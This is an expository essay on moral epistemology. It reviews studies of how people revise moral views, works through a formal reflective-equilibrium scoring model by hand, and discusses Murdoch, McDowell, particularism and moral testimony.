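Horne and colleagues inferred the fall in agreement by comparing different people, because nobody rated the principle before reading the stories. About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the second part, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did.

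Some participants may have learned only what the principle meant. Horne and colleagues accept that people who agreed with "whatever means necessary" might not have considered that this could include killing an innocent person. Learning that is still useful, since people can hardly judge a general principle without seeing what it implies. But it would mean the case corrected their understanding of the principle more than their moral views.

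The results are good evidence that people revised their views, but much weaker evidence that they verified the counterexample, because Horne and colleagues did not show anyone a bad one. They could have used a story in which a surgeon kills two healthy patients to save one. This story is at least as gruesome as the transplant case, but the principle forbids the killing, so the story is no objection to the principle. Someone checking the logic would not change her rating. If people's agreement fell just as much after this story, they would probably have been reacting to the horror of the killing.

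The intuition may also be less stable than it feels. Rehren asked people to judge the transplant case and five similar dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and some of their verdicts changed. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, the new verdicts should usually have lasted until the third session, and people who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness should have changed more often. Rehren concluded that reasons could not easily explain the changes. The order in which people read cases can also affect their verdicts, even if they are professional philosophers.

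### A semester of moral philosophy

Horne's participants read a story and received no argument about it. For *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues studied 137 Princeton students who spent a semester reading and discussing moral arguments. At the beginning and end of the course, the students rated practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty on a scale from morally wrong to morally right. For each practice, they also rated how confident they were, how much their judgment relied on intuition or emotion, and how much it relied on deliberation or analysis. Sixty-two students who were not taking the course answered the same questions.

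The philosophy students changed their views more than the others did. They also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition than before. Oktar and colleagues found that a fall in reliance on intuition predicted a change of view, though only weakly. An increase in deliberation did not predict a change of view, but it was associated with greater confidence.

Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change moral views mainly by giving people reasons to doubt their intuitions. This is plausible for a student who feels strongly that eating meat is fine and then reads a good argument against it, but the evidence that doubt causes the change is fairly weak. Students chose whether to take the course, and they may not know how much their judgments depend on intuition. Half of the class also spent time each week reflecting on how intuition can bias people. If doubt about intuitions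 were the cause, these students should have changed more than their classmates, but the exercise made almost no detectable difference. Oktar and colleagues say the exercise may have been ineffective, or they may have had too few students to detect an effect.

The students certainly read some unsound arguments, because they read papers on opposite sides of the same question and the two sides can't both be right, but there was no agreed list of which arguments were unsound. Oktar and colleagues measured how far each student's view moved, regardless of direction, so they could not tell whether the class was getting closer to the truth.

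The two studies also point to different ways of resolving a conflict between an intuition and a principle. Horne's participants mostly kept their intuition about the surgeon and became less sure of a principle, while some of the Princeton students came to trust their intuitions less. Critics of utilitarianism would welcome the change in Horne's participants, and Singer and Greene would welcome the change in the Princeton students, but we can't tell from either study which group was doing better.

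### The argument against factory-farmed meat

Moving a slider takes almost no effort, so people may say that an argument has convinced them without acting on it. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer examined what students bought for lunch. The study began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups read an article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The others read an article in which Singer argues that people should give to effective charities instead of buying luxuries. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a short video on their topic.

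Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer thought the students who read Rachels would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the discussions, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the share fell to 45% for the students who had read Rachels on meat and stayed at 52% for the others. A smaller test with $10 restaurant vouchers found no effect, with 10% of each group using them to buy something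 vegetarian.

Assignment to the two topics was only partly random. In the spring term, the researchers paired many groups that met at the same time and opened places in them gradually, so chance largely determined which one a student joined. They could not do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants also chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught about meat were vegetarians. This may have affected the results, because the share of students who agreed with Rachels ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another.

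*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a second study, run in 2019 with 730 students and with teaching assistants who had various diets. All the students read Rachels, and about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% a few days after. The film made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, so the reading and discussion were probably enough to change them. However, no untaught group answered the questionnaire for comparison.

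Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared the taught students' purchases with those of 226 students who were not taking the classes. The untaught students kept buying meat at the same rate, while among the 113 taught students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases with meat fell from 51% to 42%. The effect may not last long. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe another team's study, in which economics students learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

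These results show that an hour or two of moral philosophy can change what some students believe and eat. They are little evidence of whether the students can tell a good argument from a bad one. Neither study included an assigned reading in defence of eating meat, though the teaching assistants raised objections in discussion. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better. If those philosophers are right, the students moved towards the truth, but they might have moved just as far after reading a clever article with a false conclusion.

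Students who had read the article on charity were no more likely than the others to call spending on luxuries unethical, and were less inclined to say they planned to avoid it. This is slight evidence that students do not accept whatever they are assigned. If Singer's argument about charity is unsound and Rachels's argument about meat is sound, the students judged both correctly. But if both are sound, they failed to recognise one of them, perhaps because giving up luxuries would be a bigger sacrifice than eating less meat.

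Their classmates may have influenced them too. At the end of each discussion in the second study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced an intention to pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

### Whether the truth wins in a group

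A group can help us find out whether people recognise a right answer that they did not discover, since one member may know the answer while the others do not. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed that this depends on a problem's "demonstrability", meaning how far someone who has the correct answer can show the others that it is correct. They gave four conditions:

- The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
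- The group has enough information to solve it.
- Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes one.
- The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

When a group is asked for two factors of 8,633 and one member proposes 89 and 97, the others can confirm the answer by multiplying. Psychologists say "truth wins" when one member with the right answer is enough to convince the group. According to University of Oregon's *Group Problem Solving*, groups more often need two members with the right answer before they accept it, except on puzzles where the solution is obvious once someone has seen it. On matters of judgment, the majority tends to get its way because, as Collins explains in *Group deliberation*, people can't offer a proof that would convince the others.

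If each member of a group of five has a 30% chance of finding the right answer alone, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chance that at least two do is about 47%, and the chance that a majority does is about 16%. A group that recognises the right answer whenever one member finds it will therefore be right about five times as often as one that follows its majority.

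An experiment on cooperation comes closest to applying this measure directly to a question with a moral side. In *The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005) gave groups of six a problem in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person is tempted not to. When they made it less clear that cooperating was the right answer, fewer groups decided to cooperate. But they did this partly by changing the incentives, so the groups may have been recognising what would benefit them rather than what was right.

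Other researchers have asked groups to discuss moral dilemmas, without measuring demonstrability. If moral answers were as easy to demonstrate as the factors of 8,633, the member with the best argument should usually win, and the others should stay convinced afterwards. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2019) reports two experiments, with 3,288 and 582 people, in which groups of three tried to agree on how acceptable a controversial act was. People who held a moderate view with high confidence had the most influence. Groups often reached agreement when one such person's view lay between the extreme but less confident views of the other two. This looks more like mediation than proof, since an answer to an arithmetic problem is no more likely to be accepted because it lies between two others.

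*Compromising on Moral Issues* likewise reports that groups moved towards the opinion that most of their members already held. But in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, 221 people discussed ten dilemmas, and minorities had some influence on the group's choices while the influence of majorities was not statistically significant. We would expect minorities to have influence if correct answers tended to prevail in discussion, but a minority can also persuade a group with a bad argument.

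Whether people stay convinced is also uncertain. Keshmirian (2022) had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups were more willing than their members to break a moral rule for the benefit of the greatest number. But when people judged alone again, they were less willing than their group had been, so the discussion doesn't seem to have given them a reason that still persuaded them afterwards. Someone who has checked a multiplication, by comparison, keeps the right answer when alone. *Compromising on Moral Issues* found instead that the group's verdict did change what people thought afterwards, and found no general shift towards favouring the greatest number.

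None of these discussions had a known correct answer, so they can't show how often people reject a mistake. *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019) comes closer. It describes participants who heard other group members give the wrong answer to moral questions on which nearly everyone normally agrees. The participants often gave the same wrong answer, especially when the question was more ambiguous, and generally agreed with it in private afterwards.

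Those participants were judging verdicts. People might resist a bad argument better because they can look for the flaw. An experimenter could test this by asking one member of each group to object to the principle of always saving the most lives. Half of these members would cite the transplant case, and the rest would cite a surgeon who kills two patients to save one, an act the principle already forbids. If only the transplant case persuaded people, this would show that they can tell a real conflict with a principle from an apparent one, though they would still be relying on their intuition that the surgeon must not kill.

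## Reflective equilibrium as a way of checking a whole set of beliefs

Suppose someone believes that people should always do whatever saves the most lives, but judges in the transplant case that the surgeon must not kill the patient. She has to give up either the principle or the judgment, and she can't tell which from the contradiction alone. Many moral philosophers would tell her to consider her other beliefs too, and make whichever change leaves them all fitting together best. A person is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and her judgments about cases fit together after she has adjusted each in light of the other.

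### Goodman and Rawls

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to logic, where the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that we justify rules by showing that they agree with the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by showing that they follow the rules. Suppose a woman accepts the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening. She has woken up every morning of her life, so the rule implies that she will never die, and she amends it. A gambler who expects red because black has come up five times in a row should instead give up his inference, because it breaks a rule of probability that he has better reason to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but he thought rules and inferences needed no justification beyond their agreement with each other.

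John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgments, which a person makes calmly and confidently, without standing to gain from the answer. One of his examples is that religious intolerance is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him as saying that people have such judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations up to first principles. So both "everyone's life matters equally" and a verdict about the surgeon can be considered judgments. The person looks for principles that fit her judgments, and where they clash she may revise either. The entry points out that this differs from approaches that treat some moral beliefs as fixed.

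A person reaches a narrow equilibrium by adjusting only her own principles and judgments to one another. To reach a wide equilibrium, she must also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and background theories about matters such as human psychology. One such background theory is Singer's claim that evolution explains our horror of killing at close range. She can ignore this claim if she wants only a narrow equilibrium, but for a wide one she has to decide whether it undermines her verdict about the surgeon.

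### Scoring a set of beliefs

Philosophers used the method for decades without saying exactly what it takes for beliefs to fit together. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a definition exact enough for a computer to apply. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic, their negations, and a record of which sentences imply which.

A person's commitments are the sentences on the list that she accepts. She doesn't need a view on every sentence, and her commitments can contradict each other as long as she doesn't accept both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list. Beisbart and colleagues call these sentences the theory's principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

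The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores, all with a maximum of 1. If the list has n sentences, not counting negations, the scores are:

- Account, A = 1 − (a/n)², which measures how well the theory matches the commitments. To find a, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content about which the person has no view.
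- Systematicity, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory that gets a lot from a few principles scores well.
- Faithfulness, F = 1 − (f/n)², where f is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or now denies. She can add new commitments without losing anything.

The overall score is a weighted average,

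Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F,

where the weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

### An example by hand

The conflict over the surgeon is small enough to score on paper. Take four sentences:

- P: People should always do whatever saves the most lives.
- Q: People should save the most lives, but never by killing someone to use his body.
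- K: The surgeon should kill her patient.
- D: The driver of the runaway trolley should divert it away from five people and towards one.

P implies K and D, whereas Q implies D and not-K, so P and Q cannot both be true. Suppose a woman starts with the commitments P, not-K and D, and takes P as her theory. The content of P is P, K, D and not-Q. It contradicts her verdict about the surgeon, which adds 1 to a, and it implies not-Q, about which she has no view, which adds 0.3. So A = 1 − (1.3/4)² ≈ 0.894. S is 1 because she has only one principle, and F is 1 because she hasn't changed anything yet. Overall,

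Z = 0.35 × 0.894 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.963.

She could now keep P and accept that the surgeon should kill, or she could keep her verdict and replace P with Q.

| Her position | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three initial commitments, with P as her theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.963 |
| P, and the surgeon should kill | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Q, and the surgeon should not kill | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

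Both changes are improvements, and they are equally good because each gives up one of her three initial commitments. The model breaks such ties at random.

Another case can break the tie. Let B be the claim that a bystander should push a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. P implies B, and Q implies not-B. If the woman also started out rejecting B, keeping P would now mean giving up two initial commitments, for a score of 0.984, while switching to Q would mean giving up only one, for a score of 0.996. Under the model, she should therefore give up the principle, as Horne's participants tended to do.

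The model produces this result by counting commitments, regardless of how sure she is of each. Being far more certain about the surgeon than about P would not have broken the original tie. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

The weights on the three scores matter too. In the version with four sentences, suppose account gets 0.2, systematicity 0.3 and faithfulness 0.5. The woman would then score 0.988 by keeping all her initial commitments, including the contradiction, and only 0.969 by removing the contradiction. Beisbart and colleagues require an equilibrium to be consistent as well as to have the highest score, so with these weights she would have no equilibrium to reach. Critics have complained that the method is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, but they leave open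 who should set them.

### What the simulations found

In the model, a person reaches an equilibrium by picking the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeating the two steps until neither raises her score. Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many positions.

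But she may not stop at the best position. In 500 runs with the same seven sentences and random initial commitments, the process stopped at a position with the highest possible score 95% of the time. In another 500 runs with random weights, it did so 88% of the time.

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), Freivogel and Cacean tested the model on many more networks, each with six to nine sentences, and compared it with three variants. The results depended so much on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well any of the models works. An earlier version of the paper reports that 76% of the original model's stopping points had the highest possible score. Real people can't compare every possible set of commitments at each step, so one variant allows a change of view on only one sentence at a time. Only 33% of that variant's stopping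 points had the highest score, and the share fell as the number of sentences grew.

Beisbart and colleagues also define a stricter standard, full equilibrium, in which the score is the highest possible and the theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else. Only about 9% of the original model's stopping points met it, according to *Full RE States*, a chapter of the same study, and this share also fell as sentences were added. These averages cover many weightings that perhaps nobody would want to use, and a computer generated the networks at random, so the averages are weak evidence of how often a careful person would succeed. But the process did well at removing contradictions, which is what many philosophers mainly want from it.

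### Better and best

If someone suggests a revision to the woman with the four sentences, she can score her current position and the revised one and see which score is higher. With 30 sentences this would take longer, but she would still be comparing only two positions. The main difficulty would be making sure she knew what each theory implied.

Checking that nothing better exists is a different kind of task. If she can accept or reject each of 30 beliefs, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ways to divide them. At one a second, checking them all would take about 34 years. A computer would be much faster, but every added belief doubles the number, and 100 beliefs allow about 10³⁰ divisions. The model also allows having no view on a sentence, which makes three options for each. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley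 problem that needs 25 sentences. That gives 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, sets of commitments to consider at each step.

Sometimes a short argument can replace the search. In the version with four sentences, P and not-K contradict each other, so the woman must lose something on either account or faithfulness. With the original weights, the smallest possible loss gives her a score of 0.994, so no higher score is possible. But there may be no such argument when many beliefs support and oppose one another in complicated ways.

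In 1998, Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt used a different definition of coherence to prove that finding the most coherent set of beliefs is, in general, NP-hard. They divided beliefs into accepted and rejected. Two beliefs that support each other should go on the same side, two that conflict should go on opposite sides, and each of these constraints has a weight. The most coherent division satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. A quick method for finding it would give a quick method for solving every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

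Finding the most coherent division of beliefs, when all the demands come from conflicts, is the same problem as dividing guests between two tables so that as many pairs of enemies as possible sit apart. Computer scientists already knew that this problem was NP-hard. A host can try every arrangement of five guests, but not of 100.

The result concerns the hardest cases, and approximate methods often do well. One method guarantees a division with at least about 87% of the highest possible score. However, a score close to the maximum doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are close to right. In the example, the two top-scoring positions disagree about whether the surgeon should kill a man.

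Making small improvements can also leave someone short of the best score. In the version with the footbridge, if the woman had begun by bringing all her verdicts into line with P, her score would be 0.984. Returning to her original verdict about the surgeon would then lower it to 0.982, and keeping her new verdicts but replacing P with Q would lower it to 0.760. No change to her theory alone or to her commitments alone would raise her score, so she would probably think she had finished. Yet she could reach 0.996 by changing both at once.

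Someone else could show her that position, and she could confirm in a minute or two that it scores higher. So a moral inquirer has something like the mathematician's advantage, because a good revision can be hard to find but easy to recognise as an improvement. But she can only check that it is more coherent than what she believed before. If reflective equilibrium means the most coherent position available, she usually can't verify that she has reached it, because there may be a better one that nobody has shown her yet.

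### Bad starting points

A person could also reach a perfectly coherent position that is badly wrong. In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He applies the method without mistakes, and the belief survives. Kelly and McGrath think the belief is still unreasonable, so following the method correctly isn't enough to make moral beliefs reasonable.

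The formal model has the same problem. A man who starts out believing P, K and D can score a perfect 1 by taking P as his theory and rejecting Q. Another who starts out believing Q and D and rejecting K can also score 1, by taking Q as his theory and rejecting P. The scores don't show that either man started with the wrong beliefs.

Rawls's conditions on considered judgments exclude beliefs that people form when they are frightened or have something to gain, but the random killer may be calm and disinterested. A defender of wide equilibrium can reply that the killer would probably meet arguments that unsettle him, and that he must have other beliefs, about pain or his own death, that count against killing strangers. This is probably true of most real people. But applying it to everyone requires something like Vlastos's assumption that a person with a false moral belief always has true ones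 that contradict it, and a consistent enough fanatic might have none.

Another reply is that coherence was never supposed to be sufficient. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium takes more than a coherent position. Beisbart and colleagues take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin one reason for scoring faithfulness, which is that initial commitments have some credibility of their own and pass it on to the beliefs a person ends up with. On this view, the random killer's conclusion is unjustified because the belief he started from had no credibility to pass on.

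Kelly and McGrath anticipated this kind of reply. If the method may start only from judgments that are already reasonable, the random killer's beliefs no longer pass. But then most of what needs explaining is how the starting judgments became reasonable before the method was applied, and the method doesn't explain that. The person using it also has to tell which of her judgments are reasonable, and the killer would say that all of his are.

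Defenders can fairly answer that everyone has to start from what they already believe, and that a scientist with bad data will also reach bad conclusions by good methods. This is a good reason to use the method, since ignoring contradictions is unlikely to work better. It also means that the method checks how well a person's beliefs fit together, but she still has to rely on her starting judgments being true.

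### Testing intuitions like a telescope

Robert Cummins, in "Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium" (1998), asked for a test of the starting judgments, like the one Galileo could give his telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, people could reasonably wonder whether the telescope had produced them. He could answer by pointing it at a distant ship or building and then inspecting the same object up close. Once the telescope had proved accurate about things people could check in other ways, they had a reason to trust it about the Moon.

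Cummins thought philosophical intuitions should be tested for accuracy, but that this leads to a dilemma. Testing them requires an independent way of finding the right answers. If we don't have one, we can't tell whether our intuitions are accurate, and if we do, we can use it instead of the intuitions.

The second half of the dilemma seems too hasty. Galileo could inspect ships without a telescope, but he still needed one to study the Moon. Intuitions that had proved accurate on easy moral questions might likewise be useful on hard ones. The first half is more serious, because people who say they already know the answers to the easy moral questions are usually relying on intuition again. No one can check that torture is wrong by inspecting it up close, as Galileo could with a ship.

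Defenders of intuition reply that the demand for independent testing would rule out too much. We can't test eyesight without relying on our senses, or test memory without remembering the results. If we may trust these before testing them independently, perhaps we may trust moral intuition too. This shows that the lack of an independent test isn't enough by itself to make intuition untrustworthy. Still, touch can correct sight, and a person who misjudges a step will fall, whereas someone with a mistaken moral intuition may never notice anything wrong.

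We can partly test whether an intuition is reliable without knowing the right answer. If a thermometer gives two different readings for the same bath a second apart, it is unreliable, whatever the true temperature is. Similarly, an intuition about the surgeon is suspect if it changes from week to week for no reason, or depends on which story a person read first. Researchers have found both kinds of instability. But passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high would also give consistent readings.

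Sinnott-Armstrong makes a demand close to Cummins's, that each moral belief have some independent confirmation, and supports it with an example about wine. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California. Someone who buys a glass there and knows nothing else about it should think it 60% likely to be Californian. If it tastes Californian to her, she should raise that figure only if she is an experienced taster. Similarly, he thinks that if many moral beliefs are false, a person shouldn't trust a particular one just because it strikes her as true.

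Hermann notes that the studies Sinnott-Armstrong relies on show at most that things like tiredness or the wording of a question can interfere with people's moral judgment, not that moral beliefs in general are often false. Her main objection is that it is odd to treat one's own moral beliefs like guesses about a glass of wine. A competent moral agent has no reasonable doubt that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong, and doesn't work out how likely that is.

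That seems right about killing for fun. But both P and Q forbid it, and the woman choosing between them already agrees with everyone else that it is wrong, so that case doesn't help her choose. She needs to know whether to trust her intuition about the surgeon, which many utilitarians say they can explain away.

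## Murdoch's mother-in-law and moral perception

The woman choosing between two principles about saving lives could write both of them down, but some moral insights are harder to write down because they consist in seeing a person differently. The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) gave the best-known example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970).

In Murdoch's example, a mother, M, dislikes her son's wife, D. M thinks D is good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always childish. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and feels that her son has married beneath him. But M is a very correct person who "behaves beautifully to the girl throughout" and never shows her real opinion (quoted in Maden, 2024, *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law*).

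M could have kept this opinion of D for the rest of her life. Instead she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to think that D is refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than juvenile. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has since moved away or died, so that only M's mind can have changed.

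Murdoch was arguing against a view of morality she found in the work of Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of her time. On this view, anything real is "potentially open to different observers", and morality concerns public choices, which any normal person can make. Murdoch therefore designed her example to leave a third person with almost nothing to check. M does nothing that an observer could see, yet she seems to have done something morally good.

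### Checking M's new view

Suppose M admits to her sister that she was wrong about D. The sister might wonder whether M now sees D more accurately or is just being charitable. M can't point to any new facts, because she has only changed her opinion of the old ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Murdoch imagines that M's later view is accurate but recognises that it need not be. Murdoch can decide whether it is accurate because she invented the example, but the sister can't. In *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, Katsafanas (2024) argues that nothing in the story shows the later view to be more accurate, and that impartial observers might agree with M's earlier one. He points out that M is trying to see D "justly and lovingly" as well as accurately, and that these aims can conflict. Parents may find their newborn uniquely precious, while an observer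 sees a slimy, howling infant much like any other. Katsafanas thinks the parents' view can be better even though the observer's is accurate.

The sister could instead consider how M reached her new opinion. Katsafanas finds that Murdoch associates seeing better with four things, which are paying attention, becoming less selfish, understanding one's concepts more deeply and becoming more loving. M seems to have done well on all four, but Katsafanas argues that they don't guarantee that someone sees better. He imagines a woman who reads websites about traditional wives and sincerely comes to believe that she should be subservient to her husband. She is attentive, selfless and loving, and has thought hard about what being a wife means, but she seems to see her situation less clearly than before. Harriet, in Murdoch's novel *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*, has the same qualities, but she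 doesn't suspect her husband's nine-year affair, and when he confesses, she is tempted to call it a "scrape".

M's jealousy is a good reason to distrust her first opinion, but it doesn't show that the opposite opinion is true, because a jealous woman can be right about someone's manners. M may also have acquired a new bias, such as a wish to stay on good terms with her son.

Another difficulty is that M's old and new words describe much the same behaviour. If D calls an elderly bishop by his first name, one guest may think her pert and another spontaneous, and a recording of the party would not show which was right. Philosophers call such words thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. The sister can check part of the description. A spontaneous person doesn't calculate, so if D is casual with the bishop but very careful with anyone who could help her career, M has chosen the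 wrong word. But even if D is equally casual with everyone, the sister may think a grown woman ought to be more formal.

The sister could also find out what happens when M looks again at other people. If M ends up thinking well of all of them, including a nephew who steals from his grandmother, her good opinion of D is very weak evidence about D. If M sometimes comes to think worse of a person she had liked, she is probably doing more than being charitable. The sister needs some cases where she already knows the right answer, as Galileo did when he pointed his telescope at ships. The thieving nephew is one, but being right about him is only modest evidence that M is right about someone as ordinary as D.

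Katsafanas concludes that, for Murdoch, people recognise an improvement by comparing one view with another, without checking either against a single best view. This seems a fair description of what M does. But people who are getting morally worse can make the same comparison. Katsafanas describes Allen, a bored and disaffected man who reads websites where men blame women for their loneliness. His colleague Martha used to seem unremarkable to him and now seems oppressive. Allen presumably thinks he now sees what he used to miss. Most readers will think he has got worse, but they are relying on their own moral judgment, as Allen would say he is.

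### Why experience might be necessary

Perhaps only people with good moral judgment can tell M's case from Allen's. In Book VI, chapter 11, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle advises his readers to heed the undemonstrated sayings of experienced, older or practically wise people no less than demonstrations, because, he says, experience has given these people an eye for what is right. Earlier in Book VI, he observes that the young can become good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which take time to become familiar with. The boy in the *Meno* could check an answer in geometry within minutes by counting squares, but on Aristotle's view he would have needed years of experience to check a claim about how to act.

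This doesn't explain why experienced people can't just write down what they have learned for others to check. John McDowell gave an explanation in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He wrote that a kind person has "a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement" that situations impose on behaviour (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). McDowell thinks this sensitivity is a kind of perception that no set of rules could replace.

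Suppose someone tried to list the rules of kindness, starting with the rule that a kind person gives her friends an honest opinion of their work. A friend shows her a weak first novel on the evening before his father's funeral, and honesty can obviously wait. So she adds an exception for people in mourning. But another grieving friend is about to spend his savings on publishing his novel, and the kind thing may be to tell him the truth that night. McDowell claims that however long the list grew, applying it mechanically would sometimes be wrong. If he is right, an unkind person can't check a kind person's judgments by working through the list.

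McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a judgment no rule can capture isn't necessarily arbitrary. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and he writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. He insists that he is still doing the same thing. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, so relying on such a sense doesn't make kindness irrational. McDowell seems right about this, but almost everyone who learns to add continues the series in the same way, whereas people who have all learned the word "kind" often disagree about what kindness requires. Counting was such a good test for the boy because people agree on how to do it, and McDowell's argument doesn't show that there is similar agreement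 in ethics.

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism, goes further than McDowell. Particularism is the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, since a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The pleasure an event gives people normally counts in its favour, but a crowd's pleasure at a public execution makes the event worse. Dancy thinks all reasons can change in this way, including reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think it is blue.

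If Dancy is right, a checker has to judge how the features of a case count this time, because she can't confirm a moral verdict by adding up what each of them usually counts for. Some philosophers reply that we only need better principles, such as that pleasure counts in favour of an event unless people are enjoying someone's suffering. Particularists expect that principle to have exceptions too. For example, a crowd that enjoys a pickpocket's embarrassment when he is caught may be doing nothing wrong. Nobody has produced a complete list of exceptions, but one may still exist.

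A principle can also be true despite having exceptions. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that "snakes are venomous" is true even though only about 15% of snake species are. They call such statements generics, and "lying is wrong" may be one. It would then be true even if the householder is permitted to lie to the murderer at the door. But a person who knows only that lying is generally wrong in this way still has to judge whether a particular lie is an exception.

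Lerner and Leslie also suspect that people accept false universal principles because they confuse them with true generics. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw a picture of eight imaginary animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. In trials like this, they agreed 51% of the time that all gorps had the feature, but only 21% of the time that all *these* gorps had it. Adults did not make this mistake, though Lerner and Leslie argue that they make similar ones when the task is harder. If they are right, someone who checks the principle that lying is always wrong and feels sure of it may be responding to the truth of the weaker generic claim that lying is wrong.

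### Taking someone else's word

A person who lacks experience can still ask someone who has it. In "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), Karen Jones describes Peter, who helps interview applicants for rooms in his shared house. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. The women he lives with find some applicants sexist who seem fine to him. Peter can't check their verdict himself, but Jones argues that he can learn from them that an applicant is sexist, provided he has good reason to think they are more reliable judges than he is.

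Alison Hills thinks that people who rely on others in this way miss something important. In *Iris Murdoch, Privacy, and the Limits of Moral Testimony*, Mason (2022) retells Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but says she doesn't understand why it is wrong. Hills thinks that understanding why requires several abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words and reaching the right conclusion in similar cases. If Eleanor then wondered about leather shoes, or about eggs from a neighbour's hens, she would have to ask her friend again.

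Hills lists following an explanation and giving one as separate abilities. Eleanor might have only the first, in which case she could examine a reason she would never have thought of. But people can also follow bad explanations and find them convincing. Her ability to handle new cases is better evidence that she has grasped the reason, though she could also grasp a bad reason and apply it consistently to leather and eggs.

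Sarah McGrath asks how anyone could find out whom to trust on moral questions. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no independent check on a supposed moral expert and can only compare her verdicts with our own. When she disagrees with us, we are likely to count it against her. Someone with more moral insight than the rest of us would therefore often seem wrong to us.

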